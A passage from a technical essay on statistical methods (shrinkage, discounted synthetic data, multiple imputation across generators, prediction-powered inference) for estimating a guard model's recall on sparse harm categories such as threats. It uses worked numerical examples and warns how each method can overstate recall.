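Here yᵢ is the recall measured in category i, θᵢ is its true recall and μ is the overall mean. The sampling variance σᵢ² is the scatter of measured recall from sample to sample. The between-category variance τ² describes how much true recall differs from category to category, and collecting more prompts doesn't change it. The best estimate for a category is

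$$B\times\text{own rate}+(1-B)\times\text{overall mean},\qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Rao and Rao (2026) explain in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* that the expected squared error is Bσ² if the model is right and its parameters are known. This is always less than the σ² for the category's own rate.

In the threats category, the guard model caught 15 of 20 real prompts, so the category's own rate is 75% and σ is about 9.7 points. If the overall mean is 90% and τ, the standard deviation of true recall between categories, is 5 points, then B is 25/(25 + 94) = 0.21 and the estimate is about 87%. If τ is 10 points, B is 0.52 and the estimate is about 82%. Both estimates use the same 20 prompts, so the five-point difference comes entirely from τ.

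A team has to estimate τ from its other categories, and it usually has few of them. One simple method subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates. With 11 categories of 20 prompts each, a mean of 90% and a true τ of 5 points, the result is zero or negative about a fifth of the time. When that happens, B is zero and every category gets the same estimated recall.

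The sampling variance is also hard to estimate from few prompts. If a guard model catches 20 of 20 prompts, the usual formula p(1 − p)/n gives a variance of zero, so B is 1 and there is no shrinkage, even though 20 successes don't prove perfect recall. Rao and Rao say that, in practice, statisticians smooth the variances across areas first. Another solution is to model the counts directly, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does for benchmark accuracy.

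### A weak category can look safe

Suppose true recall is 91.5% in ten categories and 75% in an eleventh, threats. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 4.7 points, so a team that assumes 90% and 5 points is nearly right about both. With 20 prompts per category, the typical errors are as follows.

| | Own rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 categories | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
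| The ten strong categories | 6.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Threats | 9.7 points | 12.0 points |

Shrinkage reduces the error over all categories by a third but increases it for threats. The rate estimated from threats alone is about as likely to be too low as too high, while the shrunken estimate averages 87% and is almost always too high.

If the developer requires 80% recall in every category before release, the threats category fails 59% of the time when judged by the recall measured on its own prompts. With B fixed at 0.21, the shrunken estimate falls below 80% only if the guard model catches eight or fewer of the 20 prompts. This happens about once in a thousand tests, so the weak category would almost always pass.

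Total squared error counts a ten-point mistake about spam the same as a ten-point mistake about threats, and it allows gains in ten categories to offset a loss in the eleventh. Stein pointed out in 1956 that the overall gain must come with larger errors for some quantities, and that a heavy concentration of error in one of them "may be intolerable". He added that there may be little or no gain if the aim is to limit the largest single error. For severe harms, a developer's aim is often closer to limiting the largest error, because one undetected weakness can do more damage than small errors elsewhere.

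Shrinkage also makes the categories look more alike than they are. If every category had a sampling error of 9.7 points and the true rates had a standard deviation (τ) of 5, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 points and the shrunken ones only 2.3. A reader looking for the worst category among the shrunken scores will therefore underestimate how bad it is. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* describes both the excess spread of measured rates and the reduced spread of shrunken ones for American states.

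Efron and Morris offer a partial remedy, the limited-translation estimator, which shrinks each measurement but caps how far it can move. In the baseball example, shrinkage without a cap could make the expected squared error for one player up to 4.60 times that of his own record. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations cut this to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total squared error. Clemente's prediction rose to .351, close to his actual .346. But the cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 because of bad luck and went on to hit .316. With the same cap, the estimate for threats would be about 82% instead of 87%.

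Other remedies change the assumed distribution of true recall. With a normal distribution, B depends only on the variances, so a category with an unusual result gets the same proportional shrinkage as a typical one of the same size, as *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks extreme results less. This helps little with 20 prompts, because 75% is only about 1.5 standard errors below 90%, which isn't extreme.

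### Exchangeability and category-level predictors

The overall mean is a sensible target for threats only if the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the team has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect higher or lower recall in one category than in another. Clemente was not exchangeable with the other players, because his earlier seasons had shown how good he was.

Sparse harm categories probably aren't exchangeable with well-filled ones. The guard model usually had fewer real examples of them to learn from, and veiled or coded harms are harder to collect and to catch. Pulling the estimated scores for sparse categories towards those of categories with plenty of training data would therefore make the estimates too high.

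The full Fay–Herriot model replaces the common mean μ with a prediction from known facts about each category, such as the number of training examples. Only the categories' deviations from their predictions then need to be exchangeable. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the Fay–Herriot model on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types. They had results for the language model phi-4 on every question but gave the estimators only about 27 results per type, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

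The typical error was 8.2 points with the sampled results alone, and shrinking towards a common mean barely reduced it. Using the share of earlier models that had answered each type's questions correctly as a predictor reduced the error to 6.7 points. Sharing information among types from the same benchmark reduced it to 6.5, and adding predictions for individual questions reduced it to 5.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about how categories differ rather than from shrinking them towards a common mean.

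A predictor has to be accurate about whole categories, and accuracy on single questions does not guarantee this. Kawano and colleagues tried the answers of two small models as predictors. Both predicted about equally well whether phi-4 would answer a given question correctly, but the general-purpose model reduced the error to 7.2 points and the mathematics specialist only to 7.8. To estimate a guard model's recall on threats, a team could use the recall of earlier models as a predictor, but would have to measure it on the same 20 prompts. If those prompts are unusually easy, both scores will be too high.

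A second test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, grouped by chatbot and type of conversation. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the model cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7. These groups also had the lowest satisfaction, which is a reason not to assume that sparse groups are average. Averaged over groups, the intervals covered the true values close to 95% of the time, but coverage could be lower for the weakest group.

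The regression can be wrong for sparse categories because standard fitting gives most weight to areas with precise data. Rao and Rao describe an alternative called observed best prediction, which gives more weight to areas with large sampling variances because their estimates depend most on the regression. This method can be much more accurate if the regression has the wrong form. If a category has no real prompts, its estimate is the regression's prediction alone, and Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such predictions are reliable.

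Another option is to borrow only from similar categories. Stein recommended splitting large collections of quantities into groups before shrinking them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats the domains as independent. A team could likewise use data on harassment and hate, but not fraud, to estimate the threats category. This makes exchangeability more plausible, but τ is very hard to estimate with only three or four categories.

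### Use in AI evaluation

Hierarchical models, the family that includes Fay–Herriot, are still "largely absent from AI evaluation practice", according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. Some public bodies have begun to promote them. The US standards agency NIST found that a related family of models estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods when the model fitted the data, but required more assumptions. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute published software for partial pooling in *HiBayES*, and they recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

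With so few data points, the choice of prior for τ can determine the result. In their first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues give the between-domain standard deviation a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 0.9 percentage points at a recall of 90%. The example has 1,257 questions in one domain and 6,768 in the other, so the data outweighed this prior and the estimates were 47% and 84%. If a team used the same prior for the 20 threats, the estimate would stay within about a point of the overall 90%, unless the other categories clearly differed more than the prior implies. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to simulate results from the prior before fitting the model, which would reveal the problem.

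Teams can also use data to decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether chatbots help people with laboratory tasks, fitted models with and without pooling across five tasks. It chose a pooled model by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. But cross-validation usually scores average accuracy, so it can favour pooling even when pooling hides one weak category.

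### Synthetic examples as discounted evidence

Synthetic examples can enter an estimate in the same way as the other categories, as prior information. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) starts from a 1950 principle that every conjugate prior (one that keeps its mathematical form when combined with data) is equivalent to a set of made-up observations. For example, a prior on recall can be equivalent to having already seen a certain number of prompts caught and missed. Synthetic prompts can serve as these observations, and the question is how much each should count.

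Ibrahim and Chen's power prior, introduced in 2000 for data from earlier studies, answers this with a discount a₀ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

D₀ is the earlier data, L is its likelihood (the probability of that data for a given θ), and π₀ is the prior before any data. A discount a₀ of 0 ignores the earlier data, and a discount of 1 treats it like new data. With N₀ earlier observations, the prior carries about as much weight as a₀N₀ new ones, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026).

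With a weight of 0.1, the 68 catches in 80 synthetic threats count as 6.8 catches in 8 prompts. If π₀ is uniform, the most probable recall is

$$\frac{15+0.1\times 68}{20+0.1\times 80}=\frac{21.8}{28}\approx 78\%$$

If the synthetic prompts had full weight, the recall estimate would be the pooled score of 83%. If the true recall is 75% and the synthetic–real gap is 10 points, the discount reduces the bias from 8 points to 2.9. The typical error is 7.6 points, compared with 9.7 using the real prompts alone and 8.8 giving the synthetic prompts full weight. The same discount works in training if each synthetic example's contribution to the loss is multiplied by 0.1.

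A sensible weight depends on how large the gap could be. Suppose the gap is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of ω. The synthetic score then estimates real recall with variance σ₀² + ω², where σ₀² is its own sampling variance. Since a discount of a₀ inflates the sampling variance to σ₀²/a₀, the matching discount is

$$a_0=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\omega^2}$$

In 2006, Chen and Ibrahim derived a more general link between the discount and the variance of a hierarchical model, as *ANPP* (2024) recounts. For 80 synthetic threats with 85% caught, σ₀ is 4 points, so a weight of 0.1 corresponds to gaps of about 12 points in either direction. With 800 threats, the weight should fall to about 0.011, so the synthetic set is still worth only about nine prompts, and no number of threats from the same generator would be worth more. If the gap tends to be positive, as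 it was for most filters in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, the estimate will still be too high.

The weight a₀ can be given its own prior and estimated from the data, but a small sample provides very little information about it. For example, with a uniform π₀, the probability of exactly 15 catches in 20 is about 11% whether the synthetic threats have a weight of 0.1 or 1, so the real prompts give almost no reason to prefer either weight. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that with enough data, the estimated weight goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, but does not go to one even if they agree perfectly.

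Catalytic priors, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, are closer to synthetic data in the modern sense. *Catalytic Priors* (2022) describes a method in which a statistician fits a simple model to the real data, generates M artificial data points from it, and uses them as a prior for a more complex model. The prior is the likelihood of the artificial points raised to the power w/M, so their total weight is w however many there are, and they don't gain influence merely because they are easy to generate. With w = 8, each of 80 points counts as 0.1 of a real one, and each of 800 counts as 0.01.

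The simple model learns only from the real data, so its output stabilizes the estimate but adds no outside information. A language model adds what it learned from other text, which may include kinds of threats missing from the 20 real ones, but it also adds its own errors. A catalytic prior therefore justifies giving generated data less weight, but it is no reason to trust a language model's version of a threat.

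### Which resemblance to assume

Both approaches add imaginary prompts to the 20 real ones, so a team can compare them by the number of prompts they add. Shrinkage towards the overall mean is equivalent to adding p(1 − p)/τ² imaginary prompts that the guard model catches at the overall rate, where p is the category's own catch rate.

| Evidence added to the 20 real threats | Worth in prompts | Estimated recall |
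|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75% |
| Synthetic threats, weight 0.1 | 8 | 78% |
| Other categories, τ = 10 points | 19 | 82% |
| Synthetic threats, full weight | 80 | 83% |
| Other categories, τ = 5 points | 75 | 87% |

Pooling assumes that the guard model's recall on threats is similar to its recall on other harms. This assumption fails if the model learned little about threats in training, a weakness that synthetic threats might reveal. Using discounted synthetic data assumes that generated threats are similar enough to real ones to justify the chosen weight. This assumption fails if the generator writes mostly explicit threats or if the guard model was trained on the same generator's output. Pooling avoids both of these problems because it uses real prompts from other categories.

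The team can combine the two by using each category's synthetic score as a predictor in the Fay–Herriot model, which then estimates from the well-filled categories how synthetic scores relate to real ones. But this too requires exchangeability, because the team has to assume that the same relation holds for threats. If threats are sparse because real ones are veiled and hard to find, the generator may fail to produce veiled threats, and the gap between synthetic and real scores will then be larger than in the categories used to estimate it.

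## Carrying the generator's uncertainty into the result

Discounting the 80 synthetic threats limits their influence, but the estimate still depends on what one generator happened to write. Another generator would have written 80 different threats, and the guard model might have caught more or fewer of them. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when respondents skip a question. Several answers are plausible, and filling in only one hides that uncertainty. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times and includes the variation between the fills in the estimate's uncertainty.

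To use this method, a team treats the threats category as an incomplete sample. It wanted 100 real prompts and found 20, so it regards the other 80 as missing. This is only loosely analogous to survey imputation, which usually fills in single answers using the respondent's other answers. When a whole respondent is missing, *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) points out, researchers usually reweight the respondents they have. The 80 threats are like missing respondents, because the generator has no partial record to complete.

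### Why one fill understates the uncertainty

Suppose the team fills in only the outcomes, meaning whether the guard model catches each missing threat. It caught 15 of the 20 real prompts, so the team draws 80 outcomes at a catch rate of 75% and happens to get 60 catches. The completed set has 75 catches in 100, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 9.7 points for the 20 real prompts alone. The extra precision is false because the team has learned nothing new about the guard model.

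Filling each gap with its most likely value is worse. The most likely outcome for any single threat is a catch, so all 80 would count as caught and recall would be 95%. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) gives a medical example in which replacing missing body-mass values with the average for similar people makes obesity look rarer than it is. A generator that always writes the most typical threat has a similar effect, because it leaves out the unusual cases that the guard model is most likely to miss.

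### Multiple imputation step by step

Rubin set out the method in his 1987 book *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Surveys*. It has five steps:

1. Draw the parameters of the imputation model at random from their posterior, the distribution that expresses what the real data leave uncertain. In the example the only parameter is recall, and one draw might be 68% and the next 81%.
2. Fill the gaps using the drawn parameters.
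3. Analyse the completed dataset as if it were real, and record the estimate and its variance.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are M completed datasets.
5. Average the M estimates, and calculate the variance of that average as

$$T=\bar U+\left(1+\frac1M\right)B$$

Here Ū is the average within-fill variance, the ordinary sampling variance of a completed dataset. B is the between-fill variance, the variance of the M estimates around their average. The extra B/M term accounts for the limited number of fills. Without it, intervals from only a few fills would be too short, according to *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of van Buuren's textbook on the subject.

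In the example with 20 real outcomes, many fills would give a within-fill standard deviation of 4.3 points and a between-fill standard deviation of about 8.7. The combined standard error is √(4.3² + 8.7²), or 9.7 points, the same as from the real prompts alone. Multiple imputation therefore adds no information if the imputation model uses only the real data. It is still useful because people can analyse the completed datasets with ordinary methods and get a valid standard error.

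If the team skips the first step and draws every fill at a fixed rate of 75%, the fills differ only by chance, and the combined standard error is 5.8 points instead of 9.7. Sampling repeatedly from a language model omits this step by default, because the model's parameters are the same on every call. The variation among the sampled texts therefore does not include uncertainty about the parameters.

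### Five generators

A team cannot easily draw new parameters for a commercial language model, but it can switch models. The choice of generator can greatly affect results. One hate-speech detector's score fell by 0.26 when Shen and colleagues used data from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a reasoning benchmark with four versions, each generated by a different language model. None of the 12 models tested was consistently best across the four versions.

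Suppose five generators each write 80 threats, and the guard model's recall on the five sets is 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 89%. The average is 85%. In squared percentage points, the average within-fill variance is 15.8 and the between-fill variance is 13.5, so

$$T=15.8+1.2\times 13.5=32.0$$

and the standard error is about 5.7 points. Treating all 400 prompts as one independent sample would give 1.8 points. The 95% interval is about 73% to 97% with the combined variance, using the slightly larger multiplier that Rubin's method requires when there are few fills. With the 400 prompts as one sample, it is about 81.5% to 88.5%.

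More fills would barely reduce the standard error, which could not fall below √(15.8 + 13.5), or about 5.4 points, if the spread between generators stayed the same. The formula treats the fills as repeated guesses at the same 80 missing prompts, so a sixth set would improve the guess without enlarging the sample.

Adding the 20 real prompts to each fill lowers the average to about 83% and the standard error to 4.9 points, half the standard error from the real prompts alone. The extra precision comes from the generators, and it is justified only if what they learned about threats elsewhere is correct.

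The between-fill part, (1 + 1/M)B, is also the variance of the difference between the average of M draws and one more draw from the same population. The calculation therefore treats real threats as if a sixth generator of the same kind had written them. If real threats differ from all five sets more than the sets differ from one another, the standard error is too small.

The five figures also provide little evidence that the generators differ. If the guard model's true recall were 85% on every generator's threats, recall measured on samples of 80 would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, slightly more than the 3.7 observed. With 800 threats per generator, that standard deviation would fall to 1.3 points, and real differences would be easier to see.

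### Other rules for privacy releases

Statistical agencies also use multiple imputation to protect privacy. In a partially synthetic release, an agency replaces some values in its real records, such as high incomes, with imputed ones. In a fully synthetic release, it publishes only imputed records. Each kind needs its own variance formula. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin derived the formula for fully synthetic data in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation* (2003), and Reiter derived the one for partially synthetic data in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets* (2003). The last column applies each formula to the five generators.

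| Situation | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Ū + (1 + 1/M)B | 5.7 points |
| Partially synthetic | Ū + B/M | 4.3 points |
| Fully synthetic | (1 + 1/M)B − Ū | 0.6 points |

With partially synthetic data, the agency has seen the values it replaces. Estimates from the filled datasets scatter around the estimate from the original records, so averaging many of them recovers that estimate, and the variance formula needs only the B/M term to account for the fills. With fully synthetic data, the agency draws a new sample of people from a simulated population for each release. The spread between releases already includes the full sampling variance, so the formula subtracts it.

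Using the wrong variance formula can give impossible results. Reiter simulated surveys of 100 values and drew five sets of replacements for 20 values chosen at random. Over 5,000 runs, 95% intervals from the partially synthetic formula contained the true value 94.5% of the time, the same rate as intervals from the original data. The missing-data formula gave wider intervals than necessary, and the fully synthetic formula gave a negative variance in every run.

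Of the three variance formulas, the missing-data formula comes closest to the team's question, which is what 80 unseen prompts would have shown. It always gives the largest variance. The fully synthetic formula does not suit a set of generated threats, even though the set is entirely artificial. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) explains that even fully synthetic data require the partially synthetic formula if nobody simulated a population first. Both synthetic-data formulas also assume a model fitted to a complete real survey, which the team does not have.

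### Congeniality

The people who fill in missing data and the people who analyse the result often work from different assumptions. Meng (1994) called this "uncongenial" in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*. Under congeniality, the analyst's method corresponds to a Bayesian model that predicts the missing data exactly as the imputation model does, and Rubin's formula then gives the right variance. *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* (Xie and Meng, 2017) shows that without congeniality, the variance estimate can be wrong however much data there is.

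Suppose a guard model catches 80% of real threats in English and 60% of those in Spanish. A generator writes plain, explicit threats in both languages, and the guard model catches the same share of each. If 80% of the examples in each language are synthetic, the measured difference between the languages will be about 4 percentage points instead of 20. Every fill made this way shrinks the difference by the same amount, so more fills would not reveal the problem.

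Xie and Meng propose doubling the variance as a simple safeguard. For the five generators, this raises the standard error from 5.7 to 8.0 points. Doubling guarantees adequate coverage under any degree of uncongeniality, but only if the imputation model is approximately valid, so it does not protect against a generator that writes the wrong kinds of threats.

### Threats that are missing for a reason

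Whether an imputation model can be valid depends on why the data are missing. If a team loses a random tenth of its logs, the lost threats are missing completely at random, and the remaining ones represent them well. If annotators read fewer Spanish messages than English ones, the gaps depend on language, which the logs record. Statisticians somewhat confusingly call such data missing at random. Filling in each language separately can correct for these gaps. Data are missing not at random if the chance of being missing depends on the unseen value itself.

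Sparse harm categories are usually in this last situation. Suppose half of real threats are explicit and half are veiled, and users report 60% of the explicit ones but only 20% of the veiled ones. Three-quarters of the reported threats are then explicit. A generator that imitates them will preserve this mix, and refusals or filters may distort it further. As with the narrow filter described earlier, a guard model that catches 95% of explicit threats and 55% of veiled ones will have recall of about 85% on every fill but 75% on real threats. No one could detect the error from the reports alone, because they would look the same if three-quarters of all threats really were explicit.

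Reiter's simulations show how much a mismatched fill can bias an estimate and make its intervals unreliable. In one, he replaced only the values above 10 in samples with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. When he drew the fills from other values above 10, 94.5% of the intervals contained the true mean. When he drew them from all the values, the estimate fell by 2.4 and only 21% of the intervals contained the true mean. The missing-data formula, which gives a larger variance, raised this only to 29%. Reiter could choose the right values to draw from because he knew which ones he had removed, but a team with 20 reported threats does not know what its users failed to report.

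The team can still test several assumptions about the share of real threats that are veiled. With the recall figures above, overall recall is 85% if a quarter are veiled, 75% if half are, and 65% if three-quarters are. The team can give the existing veiled threats more weight instead of generating new ones for each case, a possibility Meng raised in 1994. The 20-point range is more than twice the 9-point range across the five generators, so in this example the unknown share of veiled threats matters more than the choice of generator. Weighting still requires the fills to contain veiled threats like the real ones.

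### When the generators agree

A bias that all the generators share does not affect the between-fill variance, B. If the true recall is 75%, the five generators overstate it by 10 points on average, but B would be 13.5 whether or not that average was correct. The interval of 73% to 97% only just includes the true value. If the five figures had been 84%, 85%, 85%, 85% and 86%, the standard error would have fallen to 4.1 points and the interval would have narrowed to about 77% to 93%, which excludes 75%. Closer agreement would have made the wrong estimate look more certain, and generators may agree closely because language models often write similar texts.

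Van Buuren found the same problem with repeated answers from a single model. He asked GPT-4o-mini 400 factual questions ten times each, with and without the passage that contained the answer. The answers generally became more varied when he removed the passage, as they should when information is missing. But for 41 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage and gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a question about American football, it repeatedly answered the Asian Football Confederation. A repeated wrong answer has almost no spread, so the answers alone don't distinguish it from a consistently correct one. The model is small and old by current standards, and short factual answers are easier to compare than threats.

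Research on other kinds of synthetic data has also used several generators. *Synthetic data, real errors* proposes an ensemble of generators to expose generation errors. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) notes that treating such generators as posterior draws is justified only heuristically. The justification is weaker for five commercial language models, which did not learn from the team's 20 threats and may share much of their training text.

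The five-generator calculation is therefore a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes with the generator. A team could report that recall ranged from 80% to 89% across five named generators, but the method doesn't justify calling 73% to 97% a 95% confidence interval for recall on real threats.

### Attempts to measure the uncertainty for language models

Most current methods leave out the generator's uncertainty. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) reviewed the field in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* and found that analysts often treat synthetic examples as fixed or as equivalent to real ones, which can make their conclusions invalid. The exception is methods that base the estimate on real data and use synthetic data only to make it more precise. Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider valid inference largely an open problem for methods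 that generate rare or unseen cases, the purpose closest to filling a sparse category.

Holtdirk and colleagues tested language models for multiple imputation. They took 140 questions from American opinion surveys, sampled 500 respondents for each, and deleted half the answers. They then filled the gaps with several methods and estimated how each answer related to political ideology. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the value from the full survey data. The statistical method, which fills each gap with a similar respondent's answer, was the only one tested that draws new model parameters for each fill.

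| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical imputation | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 real respondents as examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |

Real examples in the prompt helped considerably, but a team with a sparse category has few to include. With 100 examples, the language model's typical error was almost the same as the statistical method's, but its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and so missed the true value more often. Coverage also varied by topic. It was lowest on surveys about race and about gender and leadership, which are close to the subjects of a hate category, and fell to 76% in the worst survey.

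Wider intervals might not have been enough. Holtdirk and colleagues checked two questions more closely with a smaller model and found that the intervals were wide enough to account for sampling variation, but bias had shifted them. They suggest that language models may be more useful for sensitivity analyses than for primary estimates.

Two other methods use past errors to measure the bias. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) limit the number of synthetic answers. For questions that real people have already answered, they build intervals from different numbers of synthetic answers. They then choose the largest number at which the intervals still contain the real average often enough, and interpret it as the number of people the model is worth. In the threats example, an ordinary 95% interval centred on 85% stops reaching the true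 75% at about 50 synthetic prompts, so generating hundreds more would only narrow an interval that already misses the true value.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, instead generate as much synthetic data as possible and widen the interval using the gaps between real and synthetic results on earlier tasks. They tested this on average ratings of social groups in an American election survey, using 33 ratings from the previous survey as the earlier tasks. Intervals from synthetic answers alone were too narrow and badly off-centre, while the widened intervals contained the real averages about 85% of the time, as intended.

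A team could use its well-filled harm categories as the earlier tasks. Suppose it has measured the synthetic–real gap precisely in ten of them, and the largest gap is 12 points in either direction. If threats are exchangeable with the other categories, the chance that their gap exceeds 12 points is one in 11, or about 9%. Widening the interval of 81.5% to 88.5% by 12 points on each side gives about 70% to 100%, with a guaranteed coverage of roughly 86%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would take more categories than most taxonomies have. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the tasks become less alike, and a category of mostly veiled threats may well be unlike the rest.

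## Correcting synthetic results with a small real sample

The 20 real threats are direct evidence of how far a synthetic result is from the truth, so a team could use them to correct the result instead of only widening the interval around it. Statisticians have a well-established method for correcting results when a model has labelled real texts, but it doesn't carry over directly to texts that a model has written.

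### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a team has 2,200 real harassing prompts and wants to know how often a chatbot responds to them safely. A judge model marks every response, but people have time to mark only a random 200. On the other 2,000, the judge rates 88% of responses safe. On the 200 that people also marked, the judge rates 86% safe and people rate 90% safe. The judge's rate is about 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 92%.

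Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. With n texts whose true outcomes Y are known, and N further texts that have only a model's predictions f, the estimate of an average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-f(X_j)\bigr)$$

A systematically wrong judge does not bias this estimate, because the second term measures the judge's average error. The estimate's variance is Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N, so the estimate is precise when the judge usually agrees with people. If the judge and people disagree on eight of the 200 responses, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 points from the human labels alone.

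If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refinement therefore multiplies the judge's predictions by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

### Why generated texts break the correction

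The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same distribution. If they don't, the judge's error on one set may differ from its error on the other. Synthetic threats come from a different distribution than real ones, and checking the judge's labels does not change that.

Suppose people find that the chatbot responds safely to 15 of the 20 real threats (75%) and 68 of the 80 synthetic ones (85%). The obvious correction, subtracting the 10-point difference from the synthetic score, cancels out the synthetic threats and leaves the 75% score on the 20 real threats, with all of its uncertainty.

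The correction in the harassment example was precise because it was based on comparing two verdicts on the same response, which isn't possible with two unrelated sets of texts.

### One synthetic text for each real text

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) generate each synthetic text from one real text, so that the two form a pair. A team using this method would generate a synthetic twin of every real prompt, including those whose responses nobody has judged. If the chatbot tends to do well on the twins of prompts it handles well, its results on the twins help predict its results on the originals.

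The estimator uses the generalized method of moments, which looks for the values that bring certain averages as close to zero as possible. Each such requirement is a moment condition. Let θ be the share of safe responses to real threats and η the share for synthetic twins. The conditions are then:

- over the real prompts that people have judged, the outcome minus θ averages zero;
- over the twins of those same prompts, the outcome minus η averages zero;
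- over the twins of all the real prompts, judged or not, the outcome minus η averages zero.

Only the condition on judged real prompts contains θ, so bad synthetic texts cannot change what the method estimates. They can still affect its precision. Three conditions on two unknowns generally cannot all hold exactly, and the method weights them according to how the real and synthetic outcomes vary together. For a simple average in a large sample, the result is

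$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{judged}}-\lambda\,(\bar Z_{\text{judged}}-\bar Z_{\text{all}}),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

where Y is the outcome for a real prompt and Z the outcome for its twin. Suppose the chatbot responds safely to 90% of the twins of the 20 judged prompts but to only 85% of all twins. The 20 prompts were probably a little easier than average. With λ at 0.73, the estimate falls from 75% to about 71%.

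Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions about text, such as whether hedging makes online requests seem more polite, with two kinds of regression for each. GPT-4o wrote the twins and also labelled the real texts, which supplied further moment conditions. The full method had the lowest error in all eight tests, while synthetic data alone gave badly biased estimates. In some cases where human labels were scarcest, the full method cut the squared error by more than half. Its confidence intervals kept valid coverage in every test and were narrower in seven. The twins helped even when the model's labels for the real texts were already in use.

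None of these tests involved harmful text, and all had a large supply of unlabelled real texts. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and Byun and colleagues warn that the intervals may be too narrow when labels are extremely few.

### What 20 prompts become worth

Let r be the correlation between the outcome on a real prompt and the outcome on its twin. With unlimited unjudged real prompts and the best λ, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, so n judged prompts give the precision that would otherwise require n/(1 − r²). Twenty judged prompts are then equivalent to about 31 at r = 0.6 and about 22 at r = 0.3.

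A correlation of 0.6 is already hard to reach. It matches the earlier example of paired threats, in which the outcome changed from bad to good in 12% of pairs and from good to bad in 2%. The difference in safe-response rates between real threats and their twins also limits the correlation, r. If the chatbot responds safely to 75% of real threats and 85% of twins, r cannot exceed 0.73, even if every real threat that gets a safe response has a twin that does too. The 20 prompts are then worth fewer than 43 unpaired ones.

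The team also has to estimate λ from the same 20 prompts. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out in *No Free Lunch* how much this worsens the estimated average when λ weights a model's predictions, and the same algebra applies to twins. The team can use all 20 prompts for both λ and the average, or split them, estimate λ on one half and the average on the other, then swap the halves and combine the results. The table applies the paper's formulas for normally distributed data, so it is only approximate for outcomes that are either safe or unsafe.

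| Correlation r | Best λ known | λ from all 20 | λ from split halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 34 | 30 |

With 20 prompts, the correlation must exceed 0.24 for any gain, or 0.35 with splitting. Splitting looks worse in the table, but it avoids bias and gives intervals whose coverage is closer to the stated level. On protein data where predictions and true values had a correlation of 0.81, intervals computed without splitting contained the true value only 87% of the time at n = 20, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

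### No pool of unjudged threats

Every figure in the table assumes an unlimited supply of real threats that nobody has judged. A sparse category lacks these too. If the team has N real threats in total and people have judged n of them, the variance with the best λ is

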